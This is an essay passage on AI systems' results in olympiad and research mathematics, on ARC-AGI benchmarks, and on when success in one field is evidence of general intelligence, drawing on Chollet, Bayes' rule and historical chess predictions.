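AlphaGeometry 2 and TongGeometry can do nothing outside geometry. They can't even express most questions from the rest of the olympiad.

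The Lean provers have a wider reach, because Lean can express facts about computer programs as well as numbers. For example, *Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points* (2026) presents a checked proof that a fast method for multiplying large numbers always gives the right answer. Aristotle wrote a significant part of the proof, and the researchers used GPT-5, a general language model, to find relevant theorems in Mathlib and help organise the code. In principle, AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and AxiomProver could do similar work, such as proving that a piece of banking software never loses a payment.

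Someone would first have to specify in Lean exactly what the software should do. That is feasible, though often laborious, for a payment system. It isn't feasible for most other work, since nobody knows how to write "this patient is getting the right treatment" as a theorem.

The Harmonic team argue that mathematical reasoning could "unlock a much broader set of reasoning abilities". But the results they report for Aristotle are all in mathematics, so transfer to other fields is still a prediction.

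## What is different about a language model that wins the Olympiad?

The general models that reached gold-medal scores in 2025 did not use Lean. They read the six problems and wrote their proofs in English, as students do, so nobody had to translate the problems into Lean first. But they lost Lean's main advantage, which is that a program can check whether a finished proof is correct.

Google entered an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its general-purpose model spends longer on hard problems. It solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42. Luong and Lockhart write that Deep Think works on several possible solutions in parallel and combines them before answering. It kept to the students' time limit, which AlphaProof had far exceeded. The olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' and found most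 of them easy to follow.

An experimental OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the company's statements about it. The model worked under the same time limits, without internet access or tools, so it couldn't run a program to test an idea. OpenAI did its own grading. Three former olympiad medallists marked each proof separately, and a score counted only once all three agreed. The company also published the proofs so anyone could check them.

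### Was either model built for the contest?

Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers, contrasted the model with earlier systems for Go and poker, which researchers had spent years developing to master one narrow domain. Brown wrote that this one "isn't an IMO-specific model". According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people did the work in two months. They credited the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to letting the model run for hours on a problem, whereas an earlier OpenAI model had run for seconds.

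Brown's claim is about the method, and the model may still have practised olympiad mathematics. Past problems and their solutions are all over the internet, so a language model's training text will include many of them. OpenAI did not say in its statements how much of the later training used competition problems.

Google disclosed more. Luong and Lockhart report that the company trained this version of Gemini further, using reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data, and gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions and some general tips on approaching olympiad problems. They don't say whether Gemini could consult the solutions during the exam, which students aren't allowed to do. The olympiad confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system that produced them.

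Students also get years of coaching, and nobody thinks this makes them unable to do anything else. The most useful reading of "not specific" is that no part of the system works only on olympiad problems. AlphaGeometry 2 fails this test because it handles only geometry, but Gemini passes. Two months after the olympiad, an advanced version of the same model reached gold level in the leading programming contest for university students, as Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*.

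### How hard were the problems?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the two gold medals were weak evidence of progress, mainly because of bad luck with the questions. It relied on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. The ratings go up to 50 in steps of five. Chen explains in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) that a problem rated 25 is the easiest kind that could trouble a member of a top country's team.

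| Problem | Rating | Subject | How the two models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Combinatorics and geometry | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | 20 | Geometry | Solved by long calculation |
| 3 | 25 | Number theory | Solved in much the same way as people |
| 4 | 15 | Number theory | Solved in much the same way as people |
| 5 | 15 | Algebra | Solved in much the same way as people |
| 6 | 50 | Combinatorics | Wrong answer or none |

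The 2025 olympiad had five problems rated 25 or below and one rated 50, so it had none in the range where a new ability might have shown up. Only one other olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated that low, and only two others had a problem rated 50. A model that could reliably solve problems rated up to 40 would have scored 35, the same as one that could solve only those rated up to 25. Deep Think had already solved a US olympiad problem rated 30 that May. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024, so the 2025 results couldn't show that general models had caught up with it.

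Problem 1 was the easiest for people but gave the models some trouble. In it, n straight lines must cover every dot in a triangle with n dots along each side. A line is "sunny" if it isn't parallel to any side of the triangle, and the task is to find how many of the lines can be sunny. If no line runs along a whole side, each line passes through at most two of the dots on the edge, so n lines cover at most 2n of them. But the edge has 3n − 3 dots, which is more than 2n whenever n is at least 4. So some line must cover a whole side, and that line isn't sunny. Removing it leaves the same puzzle with a smaller triangle, and repeating this leads down to n = 3, which can be checked by hand.

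Chen covers the step down to a smaller triangle in one sentence. Both models got full marks, but they used paragraphs of algebra to prove the same step. Epoch AI suggests that they can't picture the smaller triangle as a person would.

Problem 6 was to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2,025 × 2,025 grid so that every row and column has exactly one bare square. The minimum is far lower than the obvious guess of 4,048, and no language model found it. OpenAI's model did acknowledge that it had not solved the problem.

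Epoch AI credits the models with reliability. Each could submit only one answer per problem, and neither left a logical gap in any of its five proofs. The models commercially available at the time were much less reliable. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had human experts grade such models on the same six problems. The best model averaged just under 40% over four attempts at each problem. A model that sometimes finds a proof has most of the necessary ideas, and Epoch AI mentions a professor who reported getting a gold-level score from an ordinary Gemini model using only better prompting and checking.

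Small gains in reliability can make a large difference in long tasks. Suppose that a proof has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete about 36% of such proofs, while one that gets each step right 99.8% of the time will complete about 90%. Most long work, including writing computer programs, has the same structure.

These proofs were also in ordinary language, which makes them harder to check than the answers to some earlier tests. The American contest AIME, previously a favourite test for language models, has whole-number answers from 0 to 999, which a program can mark instantly. An olympiad proof runs to several pages and may take an expert hours to grade. OpenAI attributed its result to new techniques for tasks that are hard to check. If those techniques work on proofs, they might work on other writing that experts can judge but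 programs can't. Proofs are a favourable case, though, because mathematicians nearly always eventually agree on whether one is valid.

### Why the colour of the medal is a poor measure

Gold required 35 points in 2025, exactly what both companies scored. In 2026 it required 29, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026). Manifold's prediction-market page *What will be the cutoff for gold in IMO 2026?* lists cut-offs as low as 24 since 2020. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points in 2024, which was a silver-medal score that year but would have comfortably earned gold in 2021.

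The jury sets the cut-off so that about one contestant in twelve gets gold, but *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices* (Myers, 2026) shows how far the distribution of scores can force it away from this share. In 2025, 72 of 630 contestants won gold, or about one in nine. Of these, 46 had exactly 35 points. Raising the cut-off by one point would have left only 26 golds, so the jury had to choose between too many and too few. In 2026 the scores were more spread out, and 55 of 666 contestants won gold, almost exactly one in twelve.

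A "gold-medal" model may therefore have solved four problems or five, depending on the year. The number and difficulty of the problems it solved are more informative than the medal, but they are still noisy measures because the exam has only six equally weighted problems.

### Full marks in July 2026

In 2026 Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 both scored 42, which is gold in any year, and the olympiad's organisers graded their solutions, as AFP reported. Xiaohongshu said the test strictly prohibited human help. As in 2025, the official grading covered only the answers, not how the systems were trained, so the scores don't establish how specialised the systems are.

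The unofficial results are more useful for that question because they come from general models that the public could use. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Axiom Math's formal prover, and all four scored 42. Das concluded that the best AI was "well past IMO math".

Cline, which makes a coding assistant, tested eight models on the same problems and published the costs in *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026). Anthropic ran its own test on Claude Opus 5 and described the test in the model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model.

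| Model | Tested by | Score | Graded by | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cline | 42 | AI models | $3.23 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Cline | 41 | AI models | $17.20 |
| Kimi K3 | Cline | 35 | AI models | $5.13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Cline | 30 | AI models | $0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 42 | AI models and human experts | Not given |

Kimi K3 scored 42 in Das's test and 35 in Cline's, which shows how much the set-up and luck can matter. Cline ran every model several times and kept the best score on each problem, so its scores are higher than a single run would give. This hardly affects the result for GPT-5.6 Sol, since other groups also got perfect scores from it, but it does affect the result for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which cleared the gold-medal cut-off by one point at a listed price of 12 cents. The listed prices also leave out the attempts that Cline discarded.

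Anthropic's test is the most careful of the three. Claude Opus 5 wrote four independent solutions to each of the six problems, with no tools, and a panel of three AI models, two of them Anthropic's own, accepted all 24. A model also wrote the marking schemes, which staff checked against published solutions. To test the panel, human experts graded one solution per problem, specified by Anthropic in advance, and gave each seven out of seven. One of the 24 attempts ran out of space and had to be rerun at a lower effort setting.

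These results resolve most of the doubts from the year before. In 2025 the gold-level OpenAI model was an unreleased experiment, and the best public models scored under 40%. A year later, anyone could get a perfect score from a public model for a few dollars. Epoch AI had also wondered whether general models could solve a really hard problem if the contest included a suitable one. The 2026 contest included several. The median contestant scored zero on Problems 3 and 6 and one point on Problem 2, and only seven people solved every problem, compared with five in 2025. Claude Opus 5 also got all 24 of its solutions right, which is much stronger evidence of reliability than one correct answer to each of five problems.

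The one doubt that more points can't remove is that these are school problems, which someone has already solved.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the central assumptions of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis is about a puzzle called 3-SAT. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) explains the puzzle with a row of switches. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three has to be in its named position. Solving the puzzle means determining whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule at once. Many practical problems in chip design and scheduling reduce to 3-SAT.

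Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. Researchers had found methods that avoid trying every setting, but the time these took still grew exponentially in the worst case. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Their exact claim was that, for some fixed number δ above zero, no method can solve every puzzle with n switches in fewer than about 2<sup>δn</sup> steps.

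With 900 switches, trying every combination takes 2<sup>900</sup> steps. A method that needs 2<sup>n/3</sup> steps for n switches cuts this to 2<sup>300</sup>, which is still far too many to run. One that needed only 2<sup>√n</sup> steps would finish in 2<sup>30</sup>, or about a billion, which a laptop can manage. The hypothesis allows the first kind of improvement, in which the exponent stays proportional to the number of switches, and rules out the second, in which it grows more slowly.

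OpenAI's model found a method of the second kind, but no computer could store a puzzle large enough for it to save time. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the best version is an exhaustive search for any puzzle with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits. The result matters for theory. Researchers had assumed the hypothesis to prove that many other problems have no fast solution, and those proofs no longer support that conclusion. Whether P equals NP remains open, because a running time such as 2<sup>√n</sup> still outgrows every fixed power of n.

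The model found the method and the proof, but people had to make the result understandable. According to 许, OpenAI asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the effort to understand, verify and publish it, and Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis. OpenAI didn't pay them or ask them to sign confidentiality agreements. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, so the team prepared a clearer one before publication.

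Lean checked the proof. Szeider separately confirmed that the theorem Lean had accepted correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Fortnow (2026) recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Anthropic announced its own refutation on the same day. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, dates the core discovery to 16 October and notes that Anthropic's method, too, beats exhaustive search only on impossibly large puzzles. Anthropic's paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The result is unlikely to be a lucky accident, because two companies reached it separately.

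### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns a function built from an infinite sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + 1/4<sup>s</sup> + …

The input s is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. Where the sum doesn't settle on a value, mathematicians use a standard extension of the function. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only at inputs whose real part is ½.

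These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula predicts the total to within 40,000. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error there is at most about 1.1 million, and that a similar limit holds for numbers too large for anyone to count the primes directly. Scientific American reported in August 2026 that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the problem because they regarded it as a waste of time.

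In Anthropic's first attempt that summer, Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Anthropic reports that Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and that after Sumner told it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. The copies wrote hundreds of short programs and ran thousands of numerical checks against known zeros. This produced a new partial result about the zeros, well short of a proof.

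In November, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the whole hypothesis. Alpöge, who unlike Sumner is a mathematician, guided the approach, but Claude's share of the work grew over time. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Expert guidance may have made the difference between August and November, but Anthropic's models had also improved in the meantime, and two attempts aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

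After the Lean community had certified the 17-million-line proof, Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks. The checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November, which is more than 200 times shorter but still longer than almost anything mathematicians normally read. Rubinstein also confirmed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, which extends the claim to a family of related functions.

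### What the research results add

These two problems had not been solved before, so no model could have been trained on their solutions. They also counter a complaint common earlier in the year. Scientific American had suggested that AI companies were searching the literature for easy problems that only looked hard. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a reputation for difficulty might itself deter people and leave simple solutions undiscovered.

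Sutherland's explanation might still fit the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The simpler proofs that followed within days suggest that a refutation was easier to find than anyone had realised, and researchers who believe a hypothesis have little reason to spend years trying to refute it. The explanation fits the Riemann hypothesis much less well, because generations of mathematicians had looked for a proof and a million-dollar prize had been on offer since 2000.

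However, famous successes don't show how often a model fails. In June 2026 a test called First Proof gave AI systems ten unseen research problems. The best system solved six, as Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The later proofs show that the headline no longer holds for AI's best work. But First Proof measured a success rate on a fixed set of problems, and the October and November results don't provide one, because a company can try many open problems and announce only the ones its model solves. Claude's 650 failed ideas show how much trial and error can lie behind a result.

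### From narrow to uneven

Claude Opus 5 is useful for more than mathematics, and engineers didn't have to build a new system for each use. A critic could say that AlphaProof, by contrast, was useful only for writing Lean proofs. Claude Opus 5 solved all six olympiad problems without tools, and it also resolved 79% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test based on real faults and requests in software projects. When Anthropic sampled ordinary conversations with the model, it found people using it for personal advice, business projects and legal documents.

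The evidence is less direct for the two research results, because OpenAI and Anthropic used internal models and may have adapted them for mathematics in ways they haven't described. Claude did rely on general skills in its August attempt, though, since it planned the work, divided it among copies of itself and wrote its own test programs.

A critic can still say that such models are uneven. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a set of tax tasks with a strict pass mark, the best model passes 10.8% of attempts, and Kimi K3, which got full marks in Das's olympiad test, passes none.

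Like Kimi K3, AlphaZero would score nothing on a tax return, but AlphaZero would fail because it can't read the form. Kimi K3 can read the form and work through it but gets it wrong, so more training might fix the problem without anyone having to design a different machine. Whether training on mathematics helps depends on how much of the skill transfers to tax returns.

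## When is a win in one field evidence of general ability?

Researchers have misjudged which wins show general ability before, usually by picking a task that seemed to require general intelligence. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three of the founders of AI, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would "seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". All strong chess players were then people, who play by thinking, so it was natural to expect that a machine would have to think too.

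Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, made the bolder prediction in the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would be general intelligences. One of them might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue took a game from Kasparov in February 1996, Hofstadter told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, Hofstadter said, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, much as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings.

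Researchers liked to call chess the fruit fly of AI, after the insect that geneticists study because it breeds quickly. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote in 1997 that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies, which would have produced some science but mostly very fast flies. He thought chess could have taught researchers how people narrow their attention to a few good moves, but faster hardware was an easier way to win tournaments.

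### Skill and intelligence

People misjudged chess programs because they reasoned from how humans get good at chess. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned to, using a general ability to learn that would have worked on many other skills. A program may have become good in some other way, so playing well doesn't show that it has this ability. Chollet argues that the intelligence behind a chess program is mostly that of the researchers who built it.

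A developer can "buy" skill for a system with built-in knowledge or with practice. Deep Blue's designers bought it largely with built-in knowledge, while DeepMind bought AlphaZero's with millions of practice games. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Without the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and skill levels, the formula is roughly:

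Intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

"Priors" are what the system knew about the task at the start, and "experience" is what it saw while learning. "Generalisation difficulty" is how far the situations it must handle differ from the ones it practised on. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same rating at a new board game, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million. The first is far more intelligent by this measure. A program that had memorised every answer in advance would score zero, because nothing in the test would be new to it.

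As with the Legg–Hutter score, there is no general way to compute the formula exactly, so it is more useful for designing tests than for grading systems.

Some writers on AI risk make a similar distinction between two ways of building AI. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each job it has to do, as DeepMind did when it trained a separate network for each board game. In the generalisation-based approach, the system learns broad skills from plentiful data and then handles jobs for which it has had little or no training. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained only to predict the next word, but it also did well on several other language tests. People generalise too. Some learn to be chief executives fairly quickly, although neither evolution nor childhood trained them for it. Hassabis similarly said, in an interview that CMSWire carried, that "general" means being able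 to learn new knowledge in any domain.

The two approaches are ends of a spectrum. Gemini's gold medal, for example, came from both broad training and extra practice at proofs. When GPT-3 was new, the people who drew the distinction thought that task-based training might automate much of medicine, law and even mathematics if developers could collect enough data. So even then, some people who took AGI seriously did not regard success in mathematics as a reliable sign of it.

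A win in one field can be good evidence of general ability without proving it. How good the evidence is depends on how the system could have won without that ability. Chollet concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of new tasks. This is right if "demonstrates" means "proves".

### How much should one win change an estimate?

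Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 100 of 1,000 AI systems are general, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being general. Suppose also that general systems win an olympiad gold medal 95% of the time and the others win one 5% of the time. Then 95 general systems and 45 others win gold. A winner has a 95 in 140 chance of being general, or about 68%, up from 10% before the win.

Now suppose that developers find specialised methods that let the non-general systems win 80% of the time. Then 720 of them win, along with the same 95 general systems. A winner's chance of being general is only 95 in 815, or about 12%. The exam is just as hard and the general systems are just as good at it, but the specialised methods are now another way to win.

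The general rule, known as Bayes' rule, is:

Odds after the win = odds before × P(win | general) / P(win | not general)

P(win | general) is the probability that a general system wins. The fraction at the end is 19 in the first case and about 1.2 in the second. If it were 1, the win would not be evidence for or against generality.

Once specialised methods exist, a failure is stronger evidence against general ability than a win is for it. In the second case, 5 general systems and 180 others fail to win gold, so a system that fails has less than a 3% chance of being general.

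The 95% figure is open to challenge, because most people are general by any reasonable standard and would still score close to zero at the olympiad. If "general" only means matching a typical human, a gold medal might even be evidence against generality, since a specialised prover is more likely to win one than a system with typical human ability. The example makes sense for general systems that have also been trained on a lot of mathematics, as large language models have.

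A second win is the strongest evidence of general ability when it comes in an unrelated field. Suppose the 815 winners attempt an unfamiliar task unrelated to mathematics, and general systems again succeed 95% of the time and the others 5%. About 90 general systems and 36 others pass, so a system that has passed both tests has about a 71% chance of being general. A win in another mathematics contest would add much less evidence, because a system that won the first would probably win the second whether or not it was general.

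The olympiad was already close to the second case when general language models won gold in 2025, since formal provers solved the same five problems that year. But a medal isn't the only evidence of general ability, because people already use models such as Claude Opus 5 for much besides mathematics. It is unclear how much of such a model's mathematical skill came from heavy practice at mathematics.

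### Which fields can a system win without being general?

A specialised system has the best chance of winning in a field where answers are easy to check, the rules are exact, practice problems are endless and results come soon after each attempt. The games AlphaZero played had all four features, but most fields have only some of them.

| Field | Cheap checking | Exact rules | Endless practice problems | Short feedback |
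|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Olympiad problems | Yes, in Lean | Yes | Mostly, since programs can generate variations | Yes |
| Research mathematics | Yes for a proof, no for whether a question is worth asking | Yes, once someone has stated the problem | Partly, since many open problems are too hard to learn from | Often slow |
| Programming | Partly, through automatic tests | Yes for the language, rarely for what the customer wants | Yes | Seconds for tests, years for design mistakes |
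| Running a company | No | No | No | Months or years |
| Experimental biology | Partly, since results are noisy | No | No | Days to years |

Chollet quotes Friedberg, an early machine learning researcher, who wrote in 1958 that there were only two ways to make a machine that could solve mathematical problems with imagination or direct an organisation. People would have to either reduce the activity to an exact science or build a machine that could act without precise instructions. Go and olympiad mathematics are close enough to exact sciences for the first way to work.

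Only part of programming can be checked automatically. A program can run thousands of tests on a piece of code in seconds, so models can practise on an enormous scale. But the tests only cover what someone thought to check. They won't show that the customer asked for the wrong feature, or that the code will be impossible to change in five years.

A company can't practise in the same way. Whether it should open a factory depends on its industry, its competitors, the government and its own culture, and nobody can simulate all of these accurately. Reinforcement learning often needs billions of steps even for fairly simple tasks, and there have been far too few chief executives to supply them. If the company does open the factory, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise.

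Biologists also have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. But researchers can sometimes isolate a part of biology that suits AI. Biologists had spent decades determining the shapes of more than 100,000 proteins by experiment, which gave AlphaFold plenty of examples with known answers. AlphaFold's success is therefore weak evidence that AI could run a laboratory.

Success at running a company would be better evidence of generality than success at Go, but harder to measure. Plenty of companies do well through luck, so an AI might have to run dozens of them for years before anyone could be sure of its skill. Games and mathematics have clear scoring, which makes success easier to measure but also helps specialised systems do well.

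### Is this too dismissive of mathematics?

Research mathematics differs from olympiad mathematics in more than length, because a hard problem may need a concept that nobody has invented yet. Lean can check the proof but can't supply the concept. In May 2026, AI refuted an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) reports that Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called this real conceptual progress and said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of finding the answer by brute force. The AI also relied on combining ideas already in the literature.

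It is hard to tell beforehand how much invention a problem needs. Some famous problems may need a new theory, while others may only need unusual skill and patience with known ideas. People also still do part of the creative work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes human researchers as setting the agenda and supplying the first strategies, although Claude found the central algorithm for 3-SAT by itself.

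One proposed test would separate invention from skilful use of other people's inventions. Developers would train a system on no human mathematics, give it only the basic axioms of set theory, and see whether it could learn to solve nearly all olympiad problems. It would have to invent most of the useful definitions itself. No olympiad winner has done anything like this. Even AlphaProof started from human text and problems.

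A second reply is that the table above can change, because people can make more fields checkable. They can write better software tests, build simulators or ask experts for detailed marking schemes. AlphaTensor worked because researchers turned a problem about matrices into a game. If people can do this for enough jobs, AI could take over much of the economy without any one system being general. But the people designing each new game would supply much of the generality. A system that could turn an unfamiliar job into a checkable problem by itself would be better evidence of general ability.

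The third reply is that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine catches up. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, observed that each time a computer learned to do something new, such as playing good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet quotes this and answers that the critics were often right, because the programs had been skilful without being intelligent. That is a fair defence of what people said about Deep Blue. But a critic who rejects every win and never names a test in advance is making a claim that no evidence could refute. Hofstadter did better by making a clear prediction in 1979 and admitting that it was wrong.

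### Can part of a field stand for all of it?

In a debate after the 2025 olympiad, one participant argued that the problems were close to the limit of human ability, came from a fairly general domain, and required proofs that a program couldn't simply mark. Most technical work has these features, the participant argued, so similar training would probably soon let language models do much of that work without being much larger.

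Another participant objected to the phrase "general domain", arguing that a system that can do everything in a general domain is generally capable, but one that can do half of it may only be good at that half. The objector drew a parallel with self-play. Evolution is a kind of self-play, since organisms compete with one another, and it produced human intelligence. AlphaZero also uses self-play, but that doesn't mean it has most of evolution's power, because most examples of a category are much weaker than the best one.

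The first participant accepted that crucial gaps might remain, but warned against always assuming so. At some point no gaps will be left, and anyone who expects another hidden obstacle after every success will fail to notice.

The objection is logically sound. A year later it was weaker within mathematics, because general models had gone from solving five olympiad problems to solving six, and then to open research problems. It still applies to inferring general ability from success in mathematics. Experiments on transfer can at least test the optimist's prediction.

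### ARC-AGI

If practice can produce skill, a good test should contain problems that nobody could have practised. Chollet designed ARC-AGI for this purpose in 2019, and later co-founded ARC Prize, the organisation that now runs it. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every closed shape with red, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle but rely only on "core knowledge" that nearly everyone has, such as an understanding of objects, counting and simple geometry.

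ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public solved every puzzle without training. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that this year's winner scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games played on a 64 × 64 grid of colours. The ARC Prize Foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that players get no instructions and have to work out the goal. The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time, so wandering around until something works earns few points.

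The best language models began at 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that ordinary people find manageable. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.78%, according to Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The same model got full marks on that month's olympiad problems and had also solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem about networks. So a model could do research mathematics while apparently failing at these games.

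Part of the explanation was the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and sends back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next and compress long histories. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the new settings.

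ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also keeps the model's hidden reasoning, using the developer's own memory features.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best standard score, at 81.2%. ARC Prize reasonably believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions. But the higher scores with the adapter are probably the fairer measure of what these systems can learn, because the adapter gives the model no information about the games, and a person who forgot everything except their notes after each move would struggle too.

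ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model with about 500 members of the public. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. When Astra could also run code, it wrote its own software for each game. For one maze with guards, it built a route-finder, added rules for combat and patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened on the screen. In doing so, it came close to turning an unfamiliar job into a checkable problem on its own.

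These results are much better evidence of general learning than a win at Go, because nobody gave Astra the rules or let it practise the test games millions of times. However, the comparison of actions includes only experience within each game. Astra had also learned from far more text than any person could read, and Chollet's formula would also include any of that text that helped.

There are also signs that developers can prepare for this kind of test without building anything like a general intelligence. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, and it scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1. Case and Danger's system, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, used no neural network and scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about as well as the third-placed system in the 2025 contest.

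More elaborate entries do better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes two systems, one for each version of the benchmark, each built around an open language model. They scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2 and 76% on ARC-AGI-3. Frieder credits the scores to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. The chance that a non-general system passes has been rising, so each new pass is weaker evidence of general ability.

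Results also don't carry over reliably from one version of a benchmark to the next. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the broader objection that ARC-AGI might measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. If ARC-AGI measured only general learning ability, the two scores should be closer.

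Live Science's article on GPT-6 Astra, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, reports OpenAI's claim that the AGI era had begun. ARC Prize disagreed. It had said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it was not raising its standard in response to the claim. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. Faisal reports that a fourth version, planned for early 2027, will test whether AI can invent new ideas.

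### Could an AI trained on the knowledge of 1911 discover general relativity?

In February 2026, Hassabis proposed training a model only on what people knew up to 1911, then testing whether it can arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. No developer could pass this test by collecting more puzzles. Hassabis said that a system able to pass it would be AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

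In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) explains why relativity makes a good case. Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but the hard part was choosing them. Einstein had very little data that called for a new theory of gravity, so finding patterns in observations would not have been enough. Zahavy argues that language models are structurally incapable of this leap.

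Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 have since weakened the general form of that claim, because Astra forms and tests explanations of unfamiliar games after a few observations. But its explanations use familiar ideas such as walls, guards and switches, whereas Einstein had to replace the idea of gravity as a force with curved space and time.

Early attempts at the test have mostly failed. 张 describes a model that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained only on material from before 1900. The model was told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses. This is close to light quanta, which Einstein proposed in 1905. But the model didn't develop the thought, and it usually just imitated the style of old physics texts.

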